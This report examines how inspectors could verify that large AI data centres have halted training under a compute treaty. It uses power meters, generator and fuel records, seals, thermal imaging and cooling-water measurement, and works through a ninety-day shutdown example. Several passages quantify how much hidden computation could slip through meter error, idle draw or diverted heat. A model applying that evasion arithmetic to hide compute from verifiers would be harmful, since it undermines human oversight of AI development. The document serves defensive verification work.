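Emissions monitors are useful mainly for large turbines. In an example by Holbrook and colleagues, a well-controlled 250-megawatt plant that runs all year emits about 241 US tons of nitrogen oxides. On the same basis, a 130-megawatt plant would emit 125 tons, above the 100-ton threshold at which American law requires a federal operating permit with regular monitoring and reports. Generating 0.65 megawatts would emit only about 0.6 tons. Thermal images can also show which machines are running, as they have at xAI's Memphis site.

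Permits help inspectors draw up the inventory because they often list the model and capacity of each generator. Thomas used them, along with satellite images, to find out what developers were really building. But a permit shows only what an operator may install or run. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for a permit that would cover 5,230 megawatts of generators, about seven times what its known gas contract could supply. A site without a permit may also be running generators. Mississippi let xAI's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit by treating them as temporary.

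These records help show afterwards whether a generator ran. Scher and Thiergart's shutdown would also disconnect the backup supply. For diesel generators, inspectors can close and seal the fuel valves and seal the output breakers in the open position. For a field of several hundred gas engines, closing the main pipeline valve is simpler, but inspectors must also look for tanks and trailers that could feed the engines downstream of the valve.

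The operator will reasonably want to keep backup power for fire pumps, alarms and any storage that stays on. One or two small generators, sized for the house load and wired only to it, would meet that need, and the rest can stay sealed. If the operator must break a seal in an emergency, the agreement should require immediate notice and a visit soon afterwards, while the rack meters keep recording.

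### Tests, outages and other innocent reasons to run

Data centres run their backup generators regularly because generators that never run may fail when the site needs them. SlashGear reports that most data centres in Loudoun County run theirs about once a week for around an hour, so a verifier who treated every engine start as a violation would raise alarms every week. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally limits testing, maintenance and other non-emergency use to 100 hours a year per engine, but there is no federal limit on emergency use.

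Generator tests could also distort the fuel accounts. If the Loudoun site with 245 generators ran all of them at full power for an hour, they would burn about 193,000 litres, more than twice what the 10²⁴-operation run above would need. An engine running without a load burns only a fraction of the fuel it uses at full power. The verifier therefore needs to measure the load during a test, not just accept that the test took place.

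The agreement can make generator tests routine. It should set the day, the hour and the generators to be tested, and require the operator to run them one or a few at a time. The generators should feed a load bank while the breakers to the racks stay sealed. Inspectors should read the hour counter, output meter and fuel gauge before and after each test. Running a 2.5-megawatt generator at full power for an hour should add one hour to the counter and 2.5 megawatt-hours to the meter, and use about 675 litres of fuel. An idle site has less to protect from a power cut than a working one, so monthly tests may be enough.

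Inspectors do not have to attend every test in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe live video visits in which the auditor tells the operator's staff where to go and what to show. A verifier could use the same method to choose which counter to read or which seal to film while the engine is running. On later visits, inspectors could take readings to check whether the video matched the equipment.

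Grid faults can also cause data centres to switch to backup generation without warning. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to move more than 3 gigawatts of demand to backup generation within seconds, according to *Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026). The headline of *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives the load that left the grid as 3.8 gigawatts. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., called it the largest such event in its history.

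The verifier can check whether a fault was real by asking the grid operator when it began and ended, and by finding out whether neighbouring sites switched to backup at the same time. The verifier can also check how much power the generators produced. At an idle site they should supply only the house load, so a site that normally uses 200 kilowatts should not produce 2 megawatts during an outage.

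Working sites have other reasons to generate power. In Texas, large customers pay for the transmission network according to their demand in the busiest 15 minutes of each summer month. Nieboer thinks some probably cut work, discharged batteries or switched to their own generators when demand reached a record in July 2026. Backup generators may also run under federal orders. *The October Tell*, by kilovar1959, describes an October 2026 order that allowed generators at large sites to run as a last resort before or during blackouts, although PJM never had to use them.

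An idle site has almost no load to move off the grid, so these programmes should rarely be the reason a generator is running there. The site might still export power in an emergency. The agreement should state whether this is allowed. If it is, the energy recorded by the export meter should match the energy recorded by the generator meters, less a small loss.

### The growth of self-supplied data centres

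Until recently, most data centres used generators only for emergencies. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* reported that data centres worldwide had about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating and 114 gigawatts planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Thomas counted 59 American data centres with about 90 gigawatts of planned capacity, 92% of it announced since the start of 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that by October the total had passed 100 gigawatts and operating capacity had nearly doubled since June.

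In Thomas's count, 60% of this on-site capacity was still only announced or in early planning, and xAI owned most of what was running. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing by the end of 2026. That is a small part of the industry, but it includes some of the largest AI sites, which an agreement would most need to cover. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines and no grid connection. Anthropic agreed in September to take over orders for gas generators that can produce up to 1.7 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*.

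Developers build their own power plants mainly to save time. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and that preparing the grid for it takes 5 to 10 years. Some governments also require or encourage on-site generation. Since December 2025, Ireland has required new data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more to provide generation on the site or nearby. Texas gives priority in its connection queue to large customers that bring their own power. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants with no public notice or hearing, which leaves verifiers fewer public documents to consult.

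The rules in the rest of the United States are still changing. PJM planned to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation, but the federal energy regulator rejected most of the plan in October, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Six regional grid operators have since proposed new rules, which differ on whether a project must bring its own supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Technology companies' commitments at the White House also focused on building their own power plants. EPRI's chief executive, Arshad Mansoor, told Semafor that this would never be enough, so many sites will probably keep using the grid too.

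Each of these plants makes the utility's records less useful to the verifier. The utility bill covers only part of the supply at a site that uses both grid and on-site power, and a site with no grid connection has no bill at all. In that case, the operator may own every electricity meter. A site's power supply can also change during a long agreement, because many developers intend to connect to the grid later and keep their generators as backup. Each new connection would require a new wiring plan and new meters.

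Other companies' records can fill some of the gap. A pipeline company meters the gas it delivers, and firms such as VoltaGrid own generators at data centres and sell the power under long-term contracts. Both have a commercial reason to measure accurately, but the government being inspected may have authority over them, as it may over a utility.

A site with no grid connection can still be a good candidate for a verified shutdown. If one pipeline supplies all its engines, inspectors can seal the main valve and leave one small generator for the house load. The wiring may be simpler to check than at a site with two grid feeds, many diesel generators and a large battery. At Shackelford County, one of the 4.25-megawatt engines might supply the whole house load, but it could also power about 4,000 H100s, so the operator would do better to bring in a smaller generator.

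## What thermal imaging can and cannot show

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. If the servers in a hall draw 8 megawatts, the site has to get rid of 8 megawatts of heat, whether the power comes from the grid, a diesel generator or a cable missing from the wiring plan. Heat can therefore reveal a power supply that the verifier's meters miss. How well an infrared camera can detect this heat depends on the site's cooling system and the amount of heat.

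### How the heat leaves the building

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the servers, and the hot air passes over coils filled with cold water. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, which is a large refrigerator. The chiller moves the heat into a second set of coils, usually on the roof or beside the building, and more fans blow outside air across them.

Liquid cooling removes heat closer to the chip. Coolant flows through a metal plate clamped to the chip and passes its heat to the building's water. In mild weather this water often needs no chiller, so pumps send it straight to dry coolers, which work like car radiators with large fans. The memory and power supplies in these servers usually still heat the air, so the hall needs some air cooling too.

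Other sites use cooling towers. Warm water trickles down through the tower, some of it evaporates, and the vapour carries the heat away.

| Where the heat goes | What warms up outdoors | How well it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Coils and fan outlets, often 10–20 °C above the air | Well |
| Dry cooler | Finned tubes and fan outlets, by a similar amount | Well |
| Cooling tower | The top of the tower and the moist air above it | Well in cold weather, poorly on a hot, dry day |
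| Outside air blown through the hall | Exhaust vents in the walls or roof | Well, but sometimes only from the side |
| River, lake or heating network | The outflow, or nothing on the site | Poorly, unless the image covers the outflow |

The temperature of the roof above the servers is a poor guide to whether they are running, because the roof is insulated and the sun heats it far more than the servers do. Transformers are a better second target. They turn about 1% of the power they carry into heat, and most of that loss grows with the square of the current. A transformer that feeds a busy hall is noticeably warm, while one that is live but supplies nothing is only slightly warmer than the air.

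Some operators may also reuse their waste heat. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a system that raises the temperature of a data centre's waste heat with heat pumps and uses it to capture carbon dioxide from the air. At such a site, the ordinary coolers could be cold while the chips were running, so the verifier needs a plan of the cooling pipes as well as the wiring.

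### Four places for the camera

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal camera converts this radiation into a temperature for each pixel. Its sensitivity is the smallest temperature difference it can detect between two surfaces, and its accuracy is how close each reading comes to the true temperature. A camera can be sensitive but inaccurate, which is a reason to compare surfaces within one image rather than rely on a single reading.

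The drone and hand-held camera figures in this table are typical of good commercial equipment, and the commercial satellite's sensitivity is a rough guess.

| Vantage point | Smallest detail | How often | Temperature performance | Operator's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public satellite (Landsat) | About 100 m | Every 8 days, mostly in daylight | Accurate to about 3 °C | Not needed |
| Commercial satellite (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | Up to daily, day or night | Probably sensitive to 1–2 °C | Not needed |
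| Aircraft or drone | Centimetres to a metre | Whenever weather and airspace rules allow | Sensitive to 0.1 °C or less, accurate to about 2 °C | Not always needed, but the state controls the airspace |
| Hand-held camera in the hall | Millimetres to centimetres | Every visit | Same as a drone | Needed |

Landsat is a series of American Earth-observation satellites whose images are free. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates the surface temperatures of cities, gives the figures of 100 metres and 3 degrees for Landsat, with 16 days between images. Two Landsat satellites are now operating, which shortens the interval to eight days. NASA's MODIS sensors pass over much more often, but each thermal pixel covers about a square kilometre.

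The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, carried a mid-wave infrared camera with 3.5-metre resolution, according to ESA, the European Space Agency. HotSat-1 failed in December 2023, and ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026) announced the first pictures from its successor in May 2026. The image seller UP42 offers daily HotSat-2 images of anywhere in the world. One scene covers 16 square kilometres, enough for most data-centre campuses.

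Some arithmetic shows why resolution matters so much. Suppose a 130-megawatt site has 130 dry coolers, each of which handles 1 megawatt, covers 30 square metres and is 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings. Together they cover 3,900 square metres. If they are spread over ten Landsat pixels, or 100,000 square metres, they raise the average temperature of those pixels by

15 °C × 3,900 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.6 °C

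The coolers would warm a Landsat pixel by well below the sensor's 3-degree accuracy, although an analyst might still find the change by comparing the site with a stable surface nearby across many images. The same coolers would warm a single MODIS pixel by only 0.06 degrees. A HotSat pixel covers about 12 square metres, so each cooler would fill two or three pixels and show up as a separate warm spot.

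Drones give finer detail, but they need a legal place to fly. Before surveying an xAI power plant in Mississippi, Evan Simon, a reporter at the news organisation Floodlight, had to get a pilot's licence and check the airspace maps. Simon told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that the height limit at a nearby park was too low to clear the trees, so he flew from the garden of a resident across the street. A winter storm had already delayed him, and the rented drone went unused for nearly a week.

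Simon did not need xAI's consent, but an inspector from a rival state would normally need the host government's permission to fly, so the agreement would have to guarantee that permission. The Treaty on Open Skies once gave its members the right to make such flights and to use infrared scanners on them, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

A fixed camera outside the fence could record the site between flights. *The Urban Observatory* (2019), a project that photographed a city skyline at many wavelengths, found that a distant infrared camera could record individual ventilation outlets switching on and off. A camera on a nearby hill or tower could monitor a data centre's coolers in the same way, day and night, if it had a clear view of them.

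Inside the hall, inspectors can use a hand-held camera to look for individual running servers. At full load, an air-cooled H100 server blows out air perhaps 15 to 20 degrees warmer than the room, which heats the grille at the back of the rack. A server that has been off for a day is at room temperature. If an inspector needs five seconds per rack, 1,000 racks take less than an hour and a half, so one visit can cover the whole hall rather than a random sample. Liquid-cooled servers give off less warm air, so inspectors can point the camera at the hoses that carry coolant away. Bare metal reflects heat from other objects, including the inspector, but a strip of matt tape on the hose prevents this.

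### Comparing the site before and after the shutdown

A single thermal image taken during a shutdown is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how warm that site should look. The verifier needs an image of the site at a known load for comparison.

The first step is to take a thermal image of the site at full load while meters record the servers' power draw. The image should cover all the coolers, exhaust vents and transformers, and a reference surface that the shutdown will not affect, such as the roof of a neighbouring warehouse. The best time is the last few hours before dawn, when the ground has lost most of the previous day's heat.

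After the operator opens the breakers, the verifier waits a day or two for the water and the building to cool. It then takes a second image at the same hour and in similar weather, while inspectors are in the hall to confirm that the chips are off. The change to look for is

change = (cooler − reference) at full load − (cooler − reference) after shutdown

Suppose the coolers are at 24 degrees and the warehouse roof is at 8 on the first night, and the coolers are at 7 and the roof is at 5 on the second. The difference between them falls by 14 degrees, from 16 to 2. The coolers themselves are 17 degrees colder, but 3 of those degrees came from the colder night, which also cooled the roof.

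The second image becomes the standard for the rest of the shutdown. The verifier takes later images without notice and compares each with both earlier ones. If the difference stays near 2 degrees, the site looks as it did when inspectors confirmed it was off, but if it rises to 9 degrees, something is producing heat.

An operator can predict when most satellites will pass and could stop the chips beforehand, so the verifier should also use drones or a fixed camera. Cooling water that has been carrying several megawatts of heat stays warm long after the chips stop, which helps the verifier detect recent use.

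### Errors that make a busy site look idle

The verifier should worry most about conditions that make warm equipment look cold, because these could hide a violation, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary visit.

Cloud is the most common of these. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a collection of satellite data for research on hot cities, warns that pixels with cloud in them read cooler than the ground below. An analyst will notice thick cloud, which hides the site completely, but could miss thin cloud, which may only lower the reading. Because an infrared camera in orbit cannot see through thick cloud, the claim in SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its satellite monitoring works "24/7, regardless of weather" cannot be right. If half the nights are cloudy, a satellite that passes over daily yields about 15 useful images a month and Landsat perhaps two.

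Wind cools the outer surfaces of the equipment, and rain cools them even more. At cooling towers, most of the heat leaves in water vapour, so the tower itself may be no warmer than the roof beside it. Where a site uses cooling towers, the verifier should use only images taken on cold nights, or measure the water instead.

Bare metal also appears cooler than it is, because it emits little infrared radiation and reflects the cold sky. UP42 supplies HotSat data as brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same radiation. This is close to the true temperature for a painted roof, but could be tens of degrees too low for a polished steel duct. The before-and-after comparison largely removes this error as long as nobody repaints or covers the equipment.

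The operator could also send the heat somewhere else. Wasil and colleagues, writing about finding hidden sites, think heat from AI chips is hard to mask, but they list underground construction and pumping heat into a large body of water as ways to do it. At a declared site, inspectors can trace every cooling pipe before the shutdown and seal the valves on those that lead elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that states could promise not to interfere with remote sensing, as in the START treaty. Such a promise should forbid covering the coolers.

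Sunlight and stored heat can make an idle site look active. The writer Masley estimates that on a sunny day a building or car park can be 20 to 35 degrees warmer than grass, while the coolers of a busy data centre may be only 15 degrees warmer than the air. Mid-wave cameras, such as those on the HotSat satellites, also pick up sunlight reflected from surfaces, which can be mistaken for heat. Night images avoid the reflection, but concrete and tarmac can stay warm for hours after sunset.

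### Whether a site runs and how much of it runs

A thermal image taken at 3.5-metre resolution on a clear, cold night should easily show whether a 130-megawatt site is running at full load or has had its power cut. Telling from the image whether the site is running at 30% or 60% load is much harder.

One reason is that the camera records only a tiny part of the heat. On a cool night, a surface 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings gives off roughly 83 watts of extra infrared radiation per square metre. The 3,900 square metres of coolers in the earlier example would give off about 0.3 megawatts this way, or 0.25% of the 130 megawatts leaving the site. Almost all the rest leaves in moving air, which is nearly transparent to the camera. The analyst would have to calculate the total from the small visible part, the fan speeds and the weather.

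Control systems slow the cooler fans when there is less heat to remove, to keep the water near a set temperature. Coolers at half load can therefore look about as warm in a thermal image as coolers at full load.

Even when measured at the chip, temperature is a poor guide to how much computing a chip is doing. Latif and colleagues ran the same stress test on two H100 servers, one liquid-cooled and one air-cooled. The liquid-cooled chips did 17% more computing but ran cooler, at 41 to 50°C under load compared with 54 to 72°C for the air-cooled chips.

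The verifier can get a rough upper limit on the load by counting warm coolers. If 4 of the 130 are warm and each is built to remove 1 megawatt, the load is probably no more than about 4 megawatts, though coolers can exceed their rating in cold weather. Four megawatts would run about 3,800 H100s, which would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days at the speed the treaty's calculation assumes.

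Smaller loads may not show up in a thermal image at all. The 610 H100s in the earlier diesel example draw 0.65 megawatts. If all 130 coolers share one water loop, that heat would warm each cooler by less than a tenth of a degree, and no satellite would detect it. The operator can make the heat easier to detect by closing the valves to all but one or two coolers during the shutdown, and inspectors can then seal the closed valves. Any heat in the loop would have to leave through the open coolers, so the verifier would know where to point the camera. But those coolers may also serve storage equipment that the agreement allows to stay on, and an image cannot distinguish that equipment's heat from the heat of a few hundred chips.

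### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The best-known thermal images of an AI site are of its power plant. xAI opened a data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines, describes a flight over the site in *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. SELC arranged the flight in spring 2025 with the volunteer pilots' group SouthWings and counted 35 turbines, nearly twice as many as the public knew about.

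The city's mayor, Paul Young, replied that he had spoken to xAI and that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use, according to the local television station WREG. Within days SELC flew over again, this time with a photographer carrying a hand-held thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat, which SELC took to mean they were running rather than in storage.

Those who replied did not dispute that 33 turbines were hot. According to a press report quoted by Willison, a webinar speaker defended xAI by saying that temporary turbines need no permit for up to 364 days. Hardiman, in *Chamber*, reports that the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, later said xAI "is demobilizing turbines" in the county.

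A turbine stays warm for hours after it stops, but xAI is unlikely to have switched off 18 turbines just before the plane arrived, so the count is good evidence that far more than 15 were in use around that time. The images do not prove that the mayor or xAI gave a false figure, because the flight took place after the mayor spoke and xAI could have started 18 more turbines in between.

Simon's survey in Mississippi went further because he could compare the images with records. In late January 2026 he flew his drone near Southaven, where xAI had parked 27 turbines on trailers for Colossus 2. Three experts, including Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, examined the images and concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that public records showed 18 had been in use since at least November.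 xAI did not respond to Floodlight, but the state regulator confirmed that turbines were operating.

A verifier should expect a gap like the one between 15 and 18 when comparing one image with several months of records. Some turbines may have been idle that day, and a single flight cannot count those. To verify a shutdown, the verifier would need many flights or the run-hour counters.

Turbines are also much easier to detect than chips because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. These surveys show that inspectors can use cheap equipment to check which generators are running, even without the operator's cooperation. They provide little evidence about whether a camera could detect a few working racks inside a building.

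### Yongbyon and other sites from orbit

The nuclear inspectors who had verified the freezes at Yongbyon left North Korea in April 2009, and outsiders have since had to judge its reactors from a distance. SatVu reports that HotSat-1 took a series of thermal images of the site's experimental light water reactor, which observers suspected was close to starting. In December 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that warm water leaving the reactor's cooling system suggested the reactor had started, but that the agency could not confirm this without access.

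The reactor is a fair comparison for a large data centre, since outside estimates put its heat output at around 100 megawatts. Remote observers could probably tell that it had begun to produce heat, but the IAEA still lacked confirmation. Verifying that a data centre is idle is harder, because the verifier wants to show that nothing has started.

SatVu also says its images of a steel plant at Dunkirk, France, indicated when operations stopped and when they returned to normal. But steel plants, like turbines, have surfaces far hotter than any cooler at a data centre.

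SatVu's main example for data centres is a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) published an image at 3.5-metre resolution in which warm chillers and transformers distinguish the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. Bitcoin miners are a good stand-in for AI chips because they also turn a large, steady power supply into heat. SatVu called the image near-real-time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023, about two years before its release. The image shows which equipment was warm at one moment, but there is no accompanying record of the site's power use to confirm which parts were active.

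Analysts already use heat to judge whether AI sites have opened. The research company SynMax used a thermal drone to confirm that two units of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus can supply 824 megawatts to its IT equipment, based on the cooling equipment visible from above, company statements, regulatory filings and drone images. This is an estimate of capacity, and the same cooling equipment would be there if every chip were off.

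Free satellite data give weaker results. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded air-quality research team, used a Landsat 8 image to show that the QTS Atlanta 1 data centre was warmer than its surroundings. The building's roof might explain the difference just as well as heat from its servers. A verifier would need to see changes over time, which the team left to future work.

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did look at changes over time, using NASA data on land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the land around more than 6,000 data centres warmed by about 2 degrees on average, and by 9 in some cases. If the servers had caused this warming, a shutdown should reverse it, and the verifier could check any large site using free data.

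Masley argues convincingly that the servers caused very little of the warming in the satellite data. The satellite pixels are at least 500 metres wide, and each one blends the data centre with the land around it. If a tenth of a pixel changes from grass to roofs and paving that are 20 degrees warmer, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2 degrees, even if the servers never run.

Masley also calculates that a 100-megawatt data centre could warm the ground within 1.6 kilometres by 0.02 to 0.05 degrees, or 1–3% of the 1.5-degree rise that Marinoni and colleagues found at that distance. All the data centre's heat, spread evenly over that circle, would come to about 12.5 watts per square metre. Masley assumes that 2–5% of this reaches the ground, because most of the heat rises or blows away.

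Masley concedes having no firm explanation for why the temperature jumps when a data centre opens rather than rising gradually during construction, though the opening dates may be imprecise. But heat from the servers should also have caused a gradual rise, because most data centres fill with servers over months or years after opening. A verifier should not expect the land around a site to cool noticeably when its chips stop.

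A more useful experiment would be to take thermal images of one data centre at several known loads and again with its power cut, taking a meter reading with each image. An operator could do this during planned maintenance.

### Measuring heat in the cooling water

If the operator lets inspectors into the plant room, they can measure the heat directly. The heat that water carries out of a hall is

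heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature difference

The mass flow is how many kilograms of water pass each second. The specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, which is about 4.18 kilojoules for water. The temperature difference is how much warmer the water is when it leaves the hall than when it enters.

Take a liquid-cooled hall with 1,000 H100 servers. If 190 kilograms of water flow through it each second and warm up by 10 degrees, the heat is

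190 × 4.18 × 10 ≈ 7,900 kilowatts

This is roughly the power the servers should draw at full load. The inspectors can attach an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of the pipe, without cutting it open, and fit a matched pair of temperature sensors. Companies that sell heat to homes bill customers using meters that work on the same principle.

If the pumps keep running at full speed during a shutdown to prevent corrosion, a 0.1-degree error in the temperature difference throws the power estimate off by 79 kilowatts, enough to run about 75 H100s. If the operator slows the flow to a tenth, the same error is worth only 8 kilowatts, or about seven H100s. The agreement should therefore require the lowest flow that protects the equipment.

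Inspectors also have to account for heat that does not come from the chips, such as the small amount the pumps add to the water. A meter on the pumps' power supply gives an upper limit on that amount. Antifreeze lowers the coolant's specific heat, so inspectors should test a sample. Part of the servers' heat leaves through the separate air-cooling system, which they also need to measure.

At a site with cooling towers, water use provides another check. Removing 1 megawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 1,500 litres of water an hour. Cooling the 610 H100s in the diesel example would evaporate up to 23,000 litres a day, which should stand out on the meter for fresh water entering a supposedly idle tower.

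Water measurements can detect tens of kilowatts of heat, while a satellite may miss several megawatts. They also detect a server whose supply cable bypasses every power meter, if its heat reaches the metered water. But they require access, and the inspectors have to protect the sensors and pipes from tampering as carefully as they protect the power meters.

### When to rely on an image and when to inspect

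Thermal images add the most when the verifier has reason to doubt the other evidence and the suspected violation is large. Suppose a state-owned utility reports that a 130-megawatt site now draws little power, but images from several clear nights show its coolers as warm as before. The government could have falsified the utility's records, but it could not easily alter images from another country's satellite. The images would show that the site was still producing a lot of heat, but not that it was training a model.

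Cold coolers on the same nights would support the declaration. If the verifier knows the cooling design and has an image of the site at full load, cold coolers make it very unlikely that most of the chips are running. A few hundred or a few thousand chips could still be running, so the verifier still needs seals and meters to check for them.

One warm cooler on an otherwise cold site is only a reason to ask questions. It may serve permitted storage, or a technician may be testing it. The verifier can compare the time of the image with the power readings and ask the operator for an explanation. If neither accounts for the heat, inspectors should visit the site. The MIRI draft treaty includes challenge inspections, which let inspectors follow up a suspicion. The IAEA already works this way, using satellite images to assess what states report and to plan its visits, as Wasil and colleagues note.

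Commercial analysts also combine thermal images with other evidence. In SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026), the firm AllSource Analysis used HotSat-2 images, gas flares and other data to judge that one unit of a Texas gas-export terminal was operating.

Suspicious thermal images also don't always lead to action. Senate EPW Committee material from 2026 cites the Memphis images in a senator's inquiry into xAI's turbines, but the Environmental Protection Agency had taken no action over the Southaven plant by then. An agreement should specify how much unexplained heat triggers a visit and how soon the operator must admit inspectors. They can then check every rack in an afternoon with a hand-held thermal camera.

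## A worked example: checking a ninety-day shutdown of 100,000 chips

Suppose that two rival states agree to a ninety-day halt, and one of them declares that the 100,000 H100s at its largest site are switched off. The site is imaginary. It has a grid connection, diesel backup and an ordinary staff of engineers, guards and cleaners, but no turbines or large batteries. The numbers in this example rest on these assumptions:

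| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks and ten halls | Invented, with the usual eight chips per server |
| Rated IT load | 130 MW | Scher and Thiergart's estimate from Nvidia's data sheet |
| Measured IT load at full use | 106 MW | 8.48 kW per server, from Latif and colleagues |
| House load during the shutdown | 2.5 MW, give or take 0.25 MW | Invented, at the same rate per chip as the earlier 8,000-chip hall |
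| Distribution panels | 625, each feeding 20 servers | Invented |
| Error of the site's main meter | 0.5% of 130 MW, or 0.65 MW | Invented, but plausible for a control-room instrument |
| Diesel store | 3.8 million litres | Typical of larger American sites |

### From unexplained power to possible computation

The verifier can turn unexplained energy into an upper limit on hidden work with one division:

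possible operations = unexplained energy ÷ energy per operation

The energy per operation is uncertain, so it is best to use two values. In the slow case, an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This works out to 3.25 picojoules per operation. In the fast case, the chip and its share of the server draw 1.06 kilowatts and perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 8-bit training. This works out to 1.06 picojoules per operation. The language-model work that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100 used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, which is between the two values. Using 8-bit numbers would not help an operator stay under the treaty's limits, because the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is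 higher.

At these rates, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows, uses 294 to 903 megawatt-hours. Spread over ninety days, that is a steady load of 136 to 418 kilowatts, or 129 to 322 chips.

The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training of a model that existed before the agreement. This limit matters more at this site because a company with 100,000 H100s almost certainly has such a model, and 13 to 32 chips could reach the limit in ninety days. The 13 chips needed in the fast case would fit in two servers.

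### The ninety days

Starting about a month before the shutdown, inspectors compare the chips with the inventory, collect signatures from them and trace the power cables. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also compare the building with its design to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. In the final week, the operator runs an agreed heavy workload while the inspectors record the power and take thermal images. They also note the fuel stock and the reading on every generator's hour counter.

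On day 0 the operator shuts down one hall at a time. Each hall should draw about 10.6 megawatts under the heavy workload, fall to about 2.3 when the jobs stop, and reach zero when the breakers open. If a hall drops by only 8 megawatts in total, the inspectors should find out why before they seal the breakers and move to the next hall.

For the first two weeks, the inspectors record how the house load changes with the weather. After that, the verifier's meters send a reading every 15 minutes, and an analyst reviews the energy balance each day. Four inspectors who live nearby check 100 randomly chosen rack seals a day and occasionally make unannounced walks through every hall with a thermal camera. At five seconds a rack, a full walk takes a little over four hours. The operator tests the generators once a month on a load bank.

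On day 90 the inspectors read every meter and counter again, remove the seals and watch the restart. The restart also tests the inventory, because a dummy installed during the shutdown cannot sign a message or bring its hall back to 10.6 megawatts. The other state would learn of the violation this way, but too late to prevent it.

### What one site-wide meter could miss

Suppose that the verifier had only the site's main meter. In the first version of the example, every chip is powered off. The meter could read 0.65 megawatts too low, which is enough power for 500 chips in the slow case. In ninety days they could perform

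500 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

In the fast case, 610 chips could perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An error of half a per cent would leave room for a prohibited training run at a site where 99.5% of the chips really were off. The error is a share of the site's full load, while the treaty's limit is a fixed amount of computing, so the same percentage error can hide more computing at a bigger site.

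The real margin is wider, because the verifier has to tolerate readings up to 0.65 megawatts above the expected value to avoid constant false alarms. If the meter is reading 0.65 megawatts too low, a hidden load of 1.3 megawatts would stay within the limit. Uncertainty about the house load adds another 0.5 megawatts in the same way. The total of 1.8 megawatts would allow between 4.3 × 10²⁴ and 13 × 10²⁴ operations.

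Watching for longer does not help much because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, averaging over time reduces a meter's random noise but not its calibration error. Inspectors could use the readings from day 0, when they know that the chips are off, to correct any error that stays constant. They could not correct for drift this way, and a meter built for 130 megawatts may drift a good deal when measuring only 2.5 megawatts.

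In the second version, every chip is powered on but idle. Measurements by Latif and colleagues imply that the 12,500 servers could draw between 22 and 27 megawatts in this state. A server that goes from idle to full load adds about 6.6 kilowatts, so about 740 working servers, or 5,900 chips, could go undetected within that range. In ninety days, they could perform between 18 × 10²⁴ and 46 × 10²⁴ operations. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a comparison of AI tools that needed only a rough figure, puts an idle H100 server at 2 to 3 kilowatts. Across the site, that range is 12.5 megawatts wide, so a verifier who relied on it could miss 15,000 working chips.

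Before the inspectors record the idle draw, they should confirm that no programs are open on the chips. By Vadari's figures, programs left open on every chip would inflate the expected reading by another 5 megawatts.

In the third version, half the chips are off and the other half do permitted work. The best available guide to how much work could be hidden is β, a measure from Kimpson and colleagues, but they derived it for a single A100, so applying it to a whole site of H100s is only an illustration. Multiplying their range of 0.41 to 1.16 by the full 16-bit capacity of 50,000 H100s over ninety days gives between 160 × 10²⁴ and 450 × 10²⁴ hidden operations. At a half-working site, a single power meter gives almost no evidence of whether the operator has kept to the limit.

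### Adding finer meters, fuel records, seals and visits

The most useful addition is a meter on each of the 625 panels. An H100 server draws at least 1.8 kilowatts when switched on, even if it does no work. If each meter can reliably detect 1 kilowatt and all the chips are declared off, the meters will detect any server running on its normal cable. They need not be especially accurate, because each one measures so few servers that a single server noticeably changes the reading.

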